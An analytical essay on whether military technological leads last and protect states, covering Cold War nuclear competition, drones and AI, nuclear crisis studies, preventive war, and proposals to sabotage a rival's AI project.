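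In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he "had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Michael Krepon, an arms-control expert, doubts that Kissinger was being honest. In Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), he cites a July 1970 memo in which Kissinger warned Nixon that American silos would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union followed. He also cites the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered Kissinger joking that the Soviets were very smart to propose banning something that only the Americans had.

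Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) quotes Nixon's Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, who later defended MIRVs as the only feasible response to the Soviet build-up, because Congress was hostile to military spending. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year at the time.

American restraint might not have prevented Soviet MIRVs. The Soviet government approved a heavy missile with MIRVs in 1969, after the United States had begun testing its own but before it had deployed any. Delaying deployment alone would probably have achieved little. A mutual ban on flight tests had a better chance, and an official advisory committee told the Nixon administration that the United States could monitor one without inspectors on Soviet soil. But hard-liners in both capitals wanted the weapons, so the Soviet Union might have refused.

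### How rivals catch up

A leader loses some of its advantage as soon as it tests or uses a weapon, because other governments are more willing to pay for a project once they know it can succeed. Nobody could be certain before July 1945 that an atomic bomb would work, but after Hiroshima every government knew that one did.

Espionage can save a rival years of trial and error. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Rivals can also take a weapon apart to learn how to make it. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan. Soviet engineers dismantled one and had their own version flying within three years.

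Other states can buy technology they lack. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributed China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing and access to foreign technology through trade and spying. Chinese applied research still couldn't produce most modern weapons by itself, except for missiles.

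Danzig's argument depends on rivals usually acquiring new technology quickly. In the summary of *Technology Roulette*, his CNAS report, he writes that proliferation "almost invariably closely follows technological innovation". The spread of nuclear weapons fits this claim well, but stealth technology does not.

### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to imitate, and that this outweighs the effects of globalization and better communications. They dispute what scholars call the "advantage of backwardness", which they describe as the belief that a country that starts behind can close the gap quickly and fairly easily by using research that others have already paid for.

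Andrea and Mauro Gilli accept that countries used to reduce a leader's advantage through imitation, espionage and reverse engineering. In *Military Technology* (2019), they list Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Stalin's Soviet Union as examples. But they contrast Germany, which built a battleship comparable to the *Dreadnought*, with China, which was struggling to bring its fighters up to American standards.

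Small flaws in parts matter more in a complex machine. Suppose a machine has ten essential parts, each of which works 99.9 percent of the time. All ten work together about 99 percent of the time. With 1,000 essential parts, all work together only about 37 percent of the time. A rival that copies the machine using parts nearly as good as the original's can therefore end up with a far worse machine. This calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, but in a real aircraft, heat or vibration from one part can make another fail.

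Jet engines are a good example. The Gillis explain in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter such as the American F-35. They judged that China was behind in engines, aerospace software and stealth. The J-15, an older and simpler Chinese fighter, also had engine trouble.

Stolen blueprints help less with such problems because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. Engineers and technicians learn it by doing the work and often cannot write it down. Ashton Carter, who later became Defense Secretary, and several co-authors concluded that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", according to Gillis's article for War on the Rocks.

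In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), political scientist Robert Farley thinks the Gillis' explanation leaves out export controls and intellectual property law, which limit a rival's access to the industrial base it needs for copying. If these are what protect the lead, it could shrink when governments relax them, however complex the weapons are. He also thinks the Gillis say too little about the arms trade, through which a country that cannot copy an advanced fighter may still be able to buy one.

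The Gillis' argument about China is also dated. The J-20, China's first stealth fighter, entered service in 2017, and China has since produced it in large numbers and flown newer tailless designs. Outsiders do not know how well these aircraft would perform against American ones, so production figures alone don't refute the Gillis. China has not caught up quickly, either. The American lead was 34 years measured from the first stealth aircraft, or 12 years measured from the F-22, which is much more similar to the J-20.

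This suggests a narrower version of Danzig's claim. The idea behind a weapon and simple versions of the weapon spread quickly, but a complex weapon that depends on skilled manufacturing can take decades to spread, particularly when the leader keeps improving its own.

Long technological leads are unusual among states that fight each other. The political scientist Stephen Biddle studied land wars between 1956 and 1992 and found that the two sides' technology was less than three years apart on average. This does not show that long leads are rare in general, since a state twenty years behind may avoid a war it expects to lose.

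### Answering a weapon without copying it

A rival can reduce the value of a lead without matching it. *Future of Warfare* (Scharre, 2015) describes military competition as a cycle of innovations, countermeasures and counter-countermeasures. The countermeasures are often much cheaper or simpler than what they defeat.

One response is to make targets harder to find. When American missiles became accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, the Soviet Union built MIRVs, but it also put missiles on mobile launchers, kept more submarines at sea and prepared reserve airfields for its bombers. This was very expensive, as Andrew Marshall would have hoped, but it preserved the Soviet ability to retaliate.

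A rival can also attack something that the advanced weapon depends on. A stealth fighter is hard to hit in the air but easier to hit on the ground. Scharre (2018), in *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare*, told Congress about a simulation in which Chinese missiles destroyed more than 200 American aircraft on the ground. Precision weapons need satellites and communications, and a commentary in Foreign Affairs (2017) describes how China watched American progress for years and developed space, cyber and electronic weapons to exploit this dependence. Russia instead gave nuclear weapons a larger role, much as Eisenhower had done when the United States was outnumbered.

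Precision and stealth gave the United States a longer lead over Iraq than over China. The United States could defeat Iraq's army in 1991 and take Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 because Iraq had neither such weapons nor a good defense against them. The advantage over China was shrinking years before China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service, since Chinese missiles could already threaten the bases and ships from which American forces would fight. The two wars with Iraq may also have shortened the American lead by showing rivals what they would have to counter.

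### Are drones and AI different?

Scharre (2026) argues that the United States has no discernible advantage in drones or AI and will not be able to gain one. This claim, made in June after the war with Iran, is much stronger than Robert Work's 2014 warning that the American margin was eroding.

His evidence on cheap drones is strong. They use parts from the hobby drone market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates, so there is little for anyone to steal. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. The American Replicator program, which began in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly but delivered only hundreds. The Pentagon now plans to produce 340,000 drones by 2027 and has committed over $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 per drone. The United States knows how to build drones but has trouble building millions of them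 cheaply.

Drones are also a cheap way to counter other weapons. Ukraine used explosive drone boats and antiship missiles to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years. One of these drone boats costs about $300,000 and can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions.

Defending against drones is expensive, at least for now. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than 100 times the usual estimate of $35,000 for an Iranian Shahed drone. This comparison is a little misleading because it leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit, and spending $4 million to save a $300 million aircraft is well worth it. Running out of interceptors is a bigger problem. The United States used about half of its Patriot missiles during the war and its aftermath, and 50 to 80 percent of its interceptors for THAAD, another missile-defense system.

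Cheaper defenses could reduce the cost advantage of attack drones. An American interceptor called Merops costs about $15,000, less than half the price of a $35,000 Shahed drone. But some recent estimates put the Shahed at only $7,000, in which case the defender still pays about twice as much as the attacker. Like other weapons, drones may lose their present advantage as countermeasures develop.

The United States still had its older lead, but the bases that supported it had become less safe. According to US Central Command figures reported in *The Middle East Power Paradox* (Stroul, 2026), the campaign demolished more than 85 percent of the facilities that Iran used to make missiles and drones. *The end of the American way of war?* (Talmadge and Karlin, 2026) argues that the United States can no longer assume that forward bases and surface ships will be safe from attack, and that this matters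 even more against opponents stronger than Iran.

The best-known AI companies are American, but Scharre thinks Chinese models are only a few months behind. One reason is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. This lets it copy much of the better model's ability for a fraction of the cost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported large-scale attempts by foreign competitors to distill their models.

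Scharre also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that as of October 2025 the best open-weight models were three months behind the best models of any kind. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the most advanced AI capabilities became available to any government or armed group in roughly three months, far faster than any of the earlier weapons spread.

The three-month figure describes models in general, though, and a model can match another's average performance while being much worse at a particular military task. The figure also dates from before Anthropic and OpenAI delayed wider release of their latest models because they feared that criminals or hostile states would use them for cyberattacks. Rivals find it harder to distill a model they cannot use. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that the most advanced cyber capabilities of the time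 would be openly available within 12 to 18 months.

Scharre considers a lead of that length worth having but does not expect it to last. He wants the United States to lengthen it by acting against distillation and keeping advanced chips from China. In January 2026, however, the Trump administration approved the sale of one of Nvidia's powerful chips there. Chips matter even if the models are equal, because computing power can't be downloaded, and a military needs enough of it to run its model constantly if it wants to analyze thousands of hours of drone video.

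A finished AI model is easier to copy than an atomic bomb, because a copy of the file works exactly as well as the original. But the factories that make the best chips are hard to copy, like the Gillis' jet engines, because they depend on specialized machines and on skills that take years to learn.

### Having a technology and fielding it well

Many states in military history were first with a technology and gained little from it. Britain pioneered aircraft carriers and had some of the world's best aircraft technology. But it put the air force in charge of naval aviation, and by the Second World War both Japan and the United States had overtaken it at sea.

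In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how far an innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an armed force has to reorganize to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so only a few navies have ever operated them on a large scale. Technologies that also have commercial uses tend to cost less and spread more widely. When an innovation is cheap but requires major reorganization, small or new organizations may adopt it before established ones do, because they have less to change. Horowitz's example is suicide bombing, but cheap drones seem to fit as well.

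A lead in AI models is only part of a military lead, which also depends on how quickly each military adopts them. Suppose that China gets an equivalent model three months after the United States, and that the American military takes 24 months to use a new model effectively while China's takes 18. China would be using it effectively after 21 months, three months before the United States. If China got the model 18 months later, the United States would be 12 months ahead. A military that adopts models faster can therefore overcome a rival's short lead. Nobody outside these governments knows the real adoption times, and they probably differ a lot between tasks.

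The American military has made some progress in adopting AI. The Pentagon has given three million military and civilian users access to large language models, and reports that over a million have used them. In the war with Iran, officers used AI to prioritize targets and plan strikes. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of language models in combat. The number of users is weak evidence of military advantage, though, because it includes anyone who has used a model, even to shorten an email.

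Using AI well may require American forces to fight differently. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study, considers how AI could affect the balance between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralized and decentralized command, and attack and defense in cyberspace. It recommends that the United States use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. The study describes its assessment as preliminary, and it concerns what AI might do more than what it has done.

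The advice to build weapons in large numbers conflicts with decades of American practice. The United States has preferred small numbers of very advanced weapons, and its armed services are organized around the people who operate them. The Navy could have put stealthy combat drones on its aircraft carriers, which would have let the carriers strike from much farther away. It instead chose drones that refuel crewed fighters, a decision Scharre attributes to the wish to save pilots' jobs.

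The U.S. government also does not own the best American models, so even if American companies lead in AI, the military has to bargain for what they make. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded access to Anthropic's technology for "any lawful use", while the company wanted limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and more than 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. In the 1950s, by contrast, the government controlled its nuclear weapons and employed or contracted the people who designed them.

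## Does a lead protect a state from attack while it lasts?

A lead could protect a state in three ways while it lasts. Better weapons make deterrence by denial easier, because a rival has little reason to start an invasion that it expects to fail. If the rival attacks anyway, the stronger state should win faster and lose fewer people. In peacetime, the rival also has to protect itself with money it could have spent on threatening others.

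Israel's air campaign over Lebanon in June 1982 is one of the best examples of a military technological lead. Syria had 19 batteries of Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles in the Bekaa Valley. Israel sent in drones so that the Syrian crews would switch on their radars, used the signals to locate the batteries, and destroyed 17 of them in one afternoon. Israeli fighters then shot down more than 80 Syrian planes without losing one in air combat. Syria had attacked Israel in 1973 but never started another conventional war against it.

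Technology was probably only part of the reason, because Egypt had made peace with Israel in 1979 and Syria no longer had a strong ally. Syria also kept fighting indirectly. It let Iran arm and train Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia that attacked Israeli troops with ambushes, roadside bombs and rockets, and in 2000 Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon. Israel's technological lead may have pushed Syria to support guerrilla attacks instead of attacking with its own army.

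### Do unequal states fight less often?

Political scientists have compared large numbers of rival states, and most of their statistics suggest that wars are more common when two states are about equal (parity) than when one is much stronger (preponderance). This contradicts an old view that parity keeps the peace because neither side can be confident of winning.

A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler examined 20 pairings of the strongest powers between 1860 and 1975. Major wars broke out in five of the ten pairings where the two powers were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other, and in none of the other ten. The sample is tiny, and the five pairings come from an even smaller number of wars. Stuart Bremer, using far more data on pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger, with roughly ten times the other's capabilities.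 This imbalance mattered less than several other factors, especially whether the two states shared a border.

The usual explanation is that when one state is far stronger, both know who would win, so the weaker one concedes without a fight. When the two are close in strength, each can believe that it would win.

These findings are encouraging for a state with a large lead, but these studies measure power by factors such as population, industrial output, troops and military spending, not the quality of weapons. A technological lead rarely makes a state ten times as strong as a serious rival. Organski and Kugler's results also suggest that the dangerous time is when a lead is disappearing. And peace between unequal states may reflect the weaker one's submission, which is good for the leader's security but not for anyone else's.

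Paul Huth studied 58 attempts between 1885 and 1984 to deter an attack on a third country. Deterrence worked more often when the defender had an advantage in forces that could fight at once or soon after the attack. Advantages that would have mattered only in a long war had little effect. If this holds for technology, a lead in research protects a state much less than a lead in weapons already in place.

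### Did the United States gain from nuclear competition?

Nuclear weapons might make a technological lead irrelevant. A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Suppose the leading state can destroy 95 percent of its rival's 300 warheads in a surprise attack and shoot down half of the rest. Seven or eight would still get through, and it's hard to think of a prize worth losing seven cities. According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, two rivals that can both retaliate on a large scale therefore gain nothing by competing further.

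The United States competed anyway, and the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues that it was right to. His book *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) covers American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979 and draws on some 20,000 pages of archival documents. He thinks a state can benefit from a nuclear lead even if its rival can still retaliate, as long as the rival worries about losing that ability. A worried rival may be more cautious about starting crises, make political concessions and divert money to protecting its arsenal. The leader's allies may also feel safer.

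Green thinks American leaders chose to compete on the quality of their weapons. The United States was good at developing technology, but its leaders had trouble getting Congress to pay for large numbers of weapons, so they used arms control to limit numbers while they kept improving accuracy, submarines and cruise missiles. James Schlesinger, the Defense Secretary, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made agreements harder to verify.

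The pressure on the Soviet Union was real. *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) collects reviews of Green's book and his reply. One reviewer, Charles Glaser, defends the theory that Green attacks, but accepts that Soviet missile submarines were more vulnerable for much of the period than outside scholars knew at the time. By the early 1970s, analysts also expected Soviet missile silos to become highly vulnerable by the mid-to-late 1980s. The Soviet Union deployed mobile missiles, modernized its submarines and changed how it operated them.

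But Glaser doubts that this made the United States much safer. Soviet submarines were most vulnerable while the silos were still hard to destroy, so the Soviet Union could probably have retaliated massively throughout. Worry about the late 1980s would not have stopped it from starting a crisis in 1975. Green concedes that uncertainty about the future does not by itself restrain a rival in the present, but he replies that a surprising change can make a rival more cautious immediately, because it wonders what else it has missed. His examples are the United States after the first Soviet nuclear test and the Soviet Union during the war scare of the early 1980s. The war scare is an awkward example, because a frightened nuclear power may also be more likely to misread a warning.

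Another reviewer, Fiona Cunningham, notes that the American documents contain little reasoning about how a better arsenal would make the Soviet Union back down while the Soviets could still destroy a handful of American cities. She also points to China, which kept a small arsenal for decades without trying to match either superpower. Green admits that his theory can't explain this. He expects China's current build-up to produce a much larger force that could survive an attack, and says his theory will have failed for China if the build-up stops well short of that.

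Some of the advantage may have existed only in theory. American leaders wanted options for a limited nuclear war that would spare Soviet cities, to give the Soviet Union a reason to spare American ones. In Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*, also about Green's book, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how two officials discovered in the 1980s that military planners had defined "city" in such a way that an attack meant to spare Soviet cities would have obliterated them all.

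Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, objects that Green exaggerates the theory he criticizes. Glaser objects more mildly that the theory always allowed a state to protect its ability to retaliate. The remaining dispute is over whether it is worthwhile to threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. Green has good evidence that American leaders thought it was and that the threat burdened the Soviet Union. There is much less evidence that the threat prevented an attack, and the Russian archives that might settle the matter are still largely closed.

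### Does the superior side win nuclear crises?

In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two studies of nuclear crises that reached opposite conclusions. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that nuclear superiority helps a state win them. He treats these crises as brinkmanship, in which both sides let the risk of nuclear war rise until one backs down. A state that would suffer less in the war can tolerate more risk.

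Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 10 to each, and in a nuclear war the superior state would lose 90 and the inferior one 190. If *p* is the risk of war, a state gains by holding out as long as (1 − *p*) × 10 is greater than *p* times its loss from war. The superior state can therefore accept a risk of up to 10 percent and the inferior one only 5 percent, so the inferior one should back down first. But if both could retaliate so heavily that the losses were 990 and 1,000, their limits would be 1 percent and 0.99 percent, and superiority would make almost no difference.

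Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied compellence, which, unlike deterrence, uses threats to make another state change what it is already doing. They found that threats from nuclear states worked no better than other threats. Nuclear weapons are useless for seizing a disputed province intact, and using them would hurt the attacker far more than winning most disputes would help it, so the target has good reason to doubt the threat.

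| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 20 crises between nuclear states, counted as 52 observations | 210 coercive threats from 1918 to 2001, most by states without nuclear weapons |
| **Comparison** | The larger arsenal against the smaller one | States with nuclear weapons against states without them |
| **Success** | A state achieves its basic goals in the crisis | The target gives in to an explicit demand |
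| **Result** | The superior side does much better | Nuclear states do no better: about 20 percent of their threats succeed, against 32 percent for other states |

*The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later chapter by Kroenig that again uses 52 observations, finds that superior states are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. But Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) point out in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that the superior and inferior sides prevailed at similar rates in the 20 crises themselves. They attribute the difference to how Kroenig counted.

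Kroenig counted the Cuban missile crisis twice, as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union. Counting this way can make a weak pattern look strong. If superiority made no difference and each crisis were a coin toss, the superior side would win at least 13 of 20 crises about 13 percent of the time. Counting every crisis twice would turn 13 wins in 20 into 26 successes in 40, and a result at least that high would appear to have only a 4 percent probability of occurring by chance. Kroenig used a statistical correction for related observations, but Sechser and Fuhrmann found errors in the variable it relied on. When they fixed the errors, his main result became weaker but survived.

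Kroenig also split crises into pairs of countries. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States and its allies even though the American arsenal was larger. But the Soviet arsenal was larger than those of Britain and France, so the same crisis produced four observations in favor of his theory. Counting them this way makes little sense if the American arsenal also protected Britain and France, as the Soviet Union had every reason to believe. When Sechser and Fuhrmann took alliances into account, the effect of superiority disappeared.

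Some of the crises may not involve coercion. In 1964 the United States flew Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. The Soviet Union protested, and Kroenig counted the episode as an American victory. But the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union, which had conceded nothing.

Kroenig, in turn, thought Sechser and Fuhrmann's data must be flawed, because he found it odd that conventional military power and the importance of the dispute don't predict success in their cases either. They replied that the same was true of his data, and that weak states often have strong reasons to resist.

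Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps have neglected how states choose which threats to make. For example, suppose a powerful state has 100 disputes. In 60, the opponent recognizes the state's power and gives way before it makes a threat. The state threatens the other 40 opponents, who are unusually stubborn, and only eight give way. A researcher who looked only at threats would find a success rate of 20 percent, although the state got its way in 68 percent of its disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this selection, but that is difficult when the easiest successes leave no record.

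The two studies also address different questions. Kroenig compares the sizes of arsenals, which is a lead in numbers more than in technology. Many of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases involve a weapon that the target lacks entirely, the clearest technological lead a state can have. Their result suggests that such a lead does little to help a state get its demands met. It doesn't show that the lead fails to prevent attacks, and they accept that nuclear weapons may be useful for deterrence.

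*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* addresses protection more directly by examining who starts crises between nuclear states. Using several measures of the nuclear balance, it finds no good evidence that superiority makes an opponent less likely to start one. This finding counts against both Green and Kroenig.

Superiority may still help in some situations. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), the states that benefit are those with weak conventional forces and a much larger nuclear arsenal than the state trying to coerce them. These states often make nuclear threats as a last resort because they can't defend themselves any other way. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) explains the conflicting results by arguing that different crises follow different logics, so the answer depends on which cases a researcher includes. With only about 20 crises to study, reclassifying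 a few can change the results considerably.

### How weaker states fight anyway

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had a better air force and, by most accounts, nuclear weapons. Egypt's President Sadat wanted to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land on the other side and force a negotiation over the Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967. He didn't expect to destroy Israel, and his troops initially stayed close enough to the canal for anti-aircraft missiles to protect them from Israeli planes. Israel recovered and eventually crossed the canal itself, but Egypt got the Sinai back under the 1979 peace treaty.

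A lead is less likely to deter a state that has limited aims and finds the present situation intolerable. Israel could threaten to defeat Egypt's army, but Egypt could gain politically even if its army lost. An Israeli threat to use nuclear weapons over a few miles of desert would not have been believable.

A related problem is the stability-instability paradox. If two nuclear states are both sure that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight on a smaller scale. Pakistan has supported militants against India, whose conventional forces are much larger. In the 2021 roundtable, the political scientist Vipin Narang observes that India has become less willing to tolerate such violence, and he thinks this explains much of the nuclear competition between the two countries.

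Pakistan has also built short-range nuclear missiles that it could use against an invading Indian army. This is an example of what *Threading the Needle* calls an "asymmetric escalation" posture, in which the weaker side makes even a limited conventional attack risky for the stronger one. India still has an advantage in tanks and aircraft, but using it has become more dangerous.

Skill can matter as much as equipment. Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that since about 1917 the outcome of land battles has depended mostly on whether armies can protect themselves from modern firepower. They do this by dispersing, hiding, moving in small groups while other units fire at the enemy, and keeping reserves well behind the front. Armies that do this well can survive against much better weapons.

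Biddle's best-known example is the Battle of 73 Easting in the 1991 Gulf War, in which American armored units destroyed much of an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade in well under an hour and lost almost nothing. The Americans had thermal sights that let them see through a sandstorm. But the Iraqis had also piled sand around their vehicles above ground, which made the vehicles easier to spot and did little to stop tank shells. They had posted too few lookouts to warn of an attack. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses later simulated the battle on computers. American losses rose sharply when they removed the American technology, and also when they corrected the Iraqi mistakes.

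In March 2002 American forces attacked al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley in Afghanistan. They had watched the area, roughly ten kilometers by ten, with drones, satellites and aircraft. According to Biddle, this surveillance had found fewer than half of the enemy positions before ground troops ran into them. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and drones in Ukraine make it hard for anyone near the front to hide. But soldiers there still survive by dispersing and digging in, much as Biddle would recommend.

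If Biddle is right, better weapons mainly increase the penalty for mistakes. The value of a lead then depends on how well the enemy fights, which the leading state doesn't control and may not know until the war starts.

Stronger states have also lost many wars. Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined conflicts from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, measured by population and armed forces. The stronger side won 88 percent of those that began between 1800 and 1849, but only 45 percent of those after 1950. He found that the weaker side did best when it avoided fighting the way the stronger side wanted to, for instance by using guerrillas against a conventional army.

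These figures weaken the case for superiority less than they seem to, because many of the wars were colonial wars or interventions far from the stronger state's territory. A lead can protect a state from invasion even if it does little to help that state control another country. The United States failed in Vietnam, but North Vietnam never threatened American cities.

### How a lead can invite attack

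A preventive attack is one that a state makes now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The danger is greatest just before the rival gains a lead, when the state about to fall behind still has a reasonable chance of winning.

Suppose two states disagree over something worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. State A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, but State B is developing a weapon that will cut A's chance to 30 percent. If A attacks now, it can expect to get 60 − 10 = 50. If it waits, B could expect to get 70 − 10 = 60 by fighting, so B will never offer A more than 40. A therefore does better by attacking now, even if it doesn't want to conquer anyone.

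B could try to prevent this by promising to leave A with 55 after the weapon is ready. If B kept its promise, both would do better than in a war today. But A knows that once B has the weapon, nothing will stop it from breaking the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even when the two sides understand each other, so better communication alone won't solve it.

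If war would do 60 in damage to each side instead of 10, attacking today would be worth nothing to A, and A would do better to wait as long as it expected to keep anything at all. A second-strike capability makes war this damaging, so it protects a state while the state builds a lead as well as afterwards.

An American naval build-up that was supposed to deter Japan gave it a reason to attack in 1941 rather than wait. In July 1940 the US Congress authorized an expansion of the Navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners estimated that their own fleet would be about 70 percent as strong as the American one at the end of 1941, but only 30 percent as strong by 1944. The American oil embargo of 1941 was a more urgent reason to fight, since it would eventually have left Japan's navy without fuel.

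In 1914, Germany's leaders feared losing their military advantage over Russia, which was expanding its army and railways and expected to finish around 1917. Germany's foreign secretary later said that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, had urged him that spring to bring about a war while Germany could still win it. Historians disagree about how much this fear influenced the decision for war.

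A state in the lead may also attack rivals that are catching up, and it may have to keep attacking to preserve its lead. Some American officials and commentators proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear arsenal, but Truman and Eisenhower rejected the idea. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then started a larger, secret program to make material for a bomb. The United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025 and was at war with Iran again eight months later.

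### Would states sabotage a rival's AI?

The same problem could arise with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the United States or China thought its rival was about to build superintelligence, it might fear being subjugated economically, technologically and militarily. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

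In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. They argue that a state would see such a bid as a threat to its survival whether it succeeded or failed, because the rival could either dominate everyone else or lose control of its AI and put everyone at risk.

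A threatened state would have several options short of war. It could spy on the project, secretly corrupt the software or data used to train the AI, or attack the power plants and cooling systems that data centers need. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think neither side will make an all-out bid for dominance if both expect this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would respond, build data centers away from cities, and agree on ways to inspect each other's projects.

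Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, question MAIM and its comparison with nuclear deterrence. An important weakness in the comparison is that MAIM would require a state to attack before it suffered any harm, based on what its spies believed about a computer program. A state threatens nuclear retaliation so that it never has to carry it out, and it would retaliate only after an attack that nobody could miss. MAIM is therefore much closer to preventive attack than to retaliation.

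It is also unclear what should trigger the sabotage. AI systems improve through many small steps, and a project to build superintelligence may look much like ordinary commercial research. A state might act early and attack a company that was only improving a chatbot, or wait for certainty and act too late. Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country could also start the great-power war that the policy is supposed to avoid.

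Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, the threat of sabotage will exist regardless, and governments can only choose whether to manage it. This is a good answer to people who would prefer a world without such threats, but a weaker one to the objection that the threats may not work, since a government desperate to stop a project can still fail to detect it in time.

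Sabotage would also have to cause more than a short delay. The Stuxnet malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months. An AI developer could keep copies of its model in several places, and the threat of sabotage would give it more reason to hide them.

Even a short delay from sabotage can reverse a short lead. If the leader is three months ahead and sabotage delays it by six, its rival ends up three months ahead. The former leader then has the same reason to sabotage its rival, and neither state can easily tell whether the other is trying to prevent dominance or achieve it.

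## Can deterrence reduce accidents?

Sabotage and preventive attacks are choices, so a threat can sometimes prevent them. Richard Danzig's argument concerns harm that nobody chooses. In *Technology Roulette*, his 2018 report for CNAS, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. States want superiority largely because it deters attacks, but deterrence does nothing about accidents.
2. The technologies that now promise a lead, such as AI, autonomous systems and synthetic biology, are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. Their owners will sometimes lose control of them.
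3. Other countries soon acquire the same technologies, and will probably have lower safety standards and less money to spend on meeting them.
4. Progress towards superiority will therefore tend to increase the risk of loss of control.

Danzig wrote for national security officials, with a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. These officials could accept every step of his argument and still build the weapons, because his conclusion is about accidents, not the total risk.

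### Why would states lose control of their weapons?

Deterrence can probably reduce carelessness only a little, and it can't stop a sensor from icing over. Drivers who have to pay for the damage they cause have a reason to maintain their brakes, and a government that expected retaliation if an engineered virus escaped would have a reason to spend more on its laboratories. But deterrence is harder between states, because the victim would have to prove where the virus came from and then punish a country that had meant no harm.

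A new, complex and opaque weapon is hard to control even by itself, and it also reacts to other systems. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. A navy with 20 automated systems has 190 pairs of systems that might affect each other. When it meets a rival with another 20, there are 780 pairs. Each navy can test its own 190 pairs in peacetime, but not the 400 that combine one of its systems with one of its rival's.

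Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), an article based on an interview with Danzig, similarly argues that companies can test self-driving cars on public roads, but a military can't rehearse against its real enemy, who will try to surprise it.

Danzig expects these technologies to produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll was this kind of accident. The explosion was much larger than its designers had estimated, and the fallout contaminated more than 600 people.

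Danzig cites August 1914 as an example of an emergent effect, which arises when systems interact and which none of them would produce alone. Railways, telegraphs and mass mobilization together produced the pressure to move first. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without also attacking France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. The head of the army's railway section later disputed this, insisting that the trains could have handled the change. Technology limited what the Kaiser's advisers thought possible, but they may have had more choice than they admitted.

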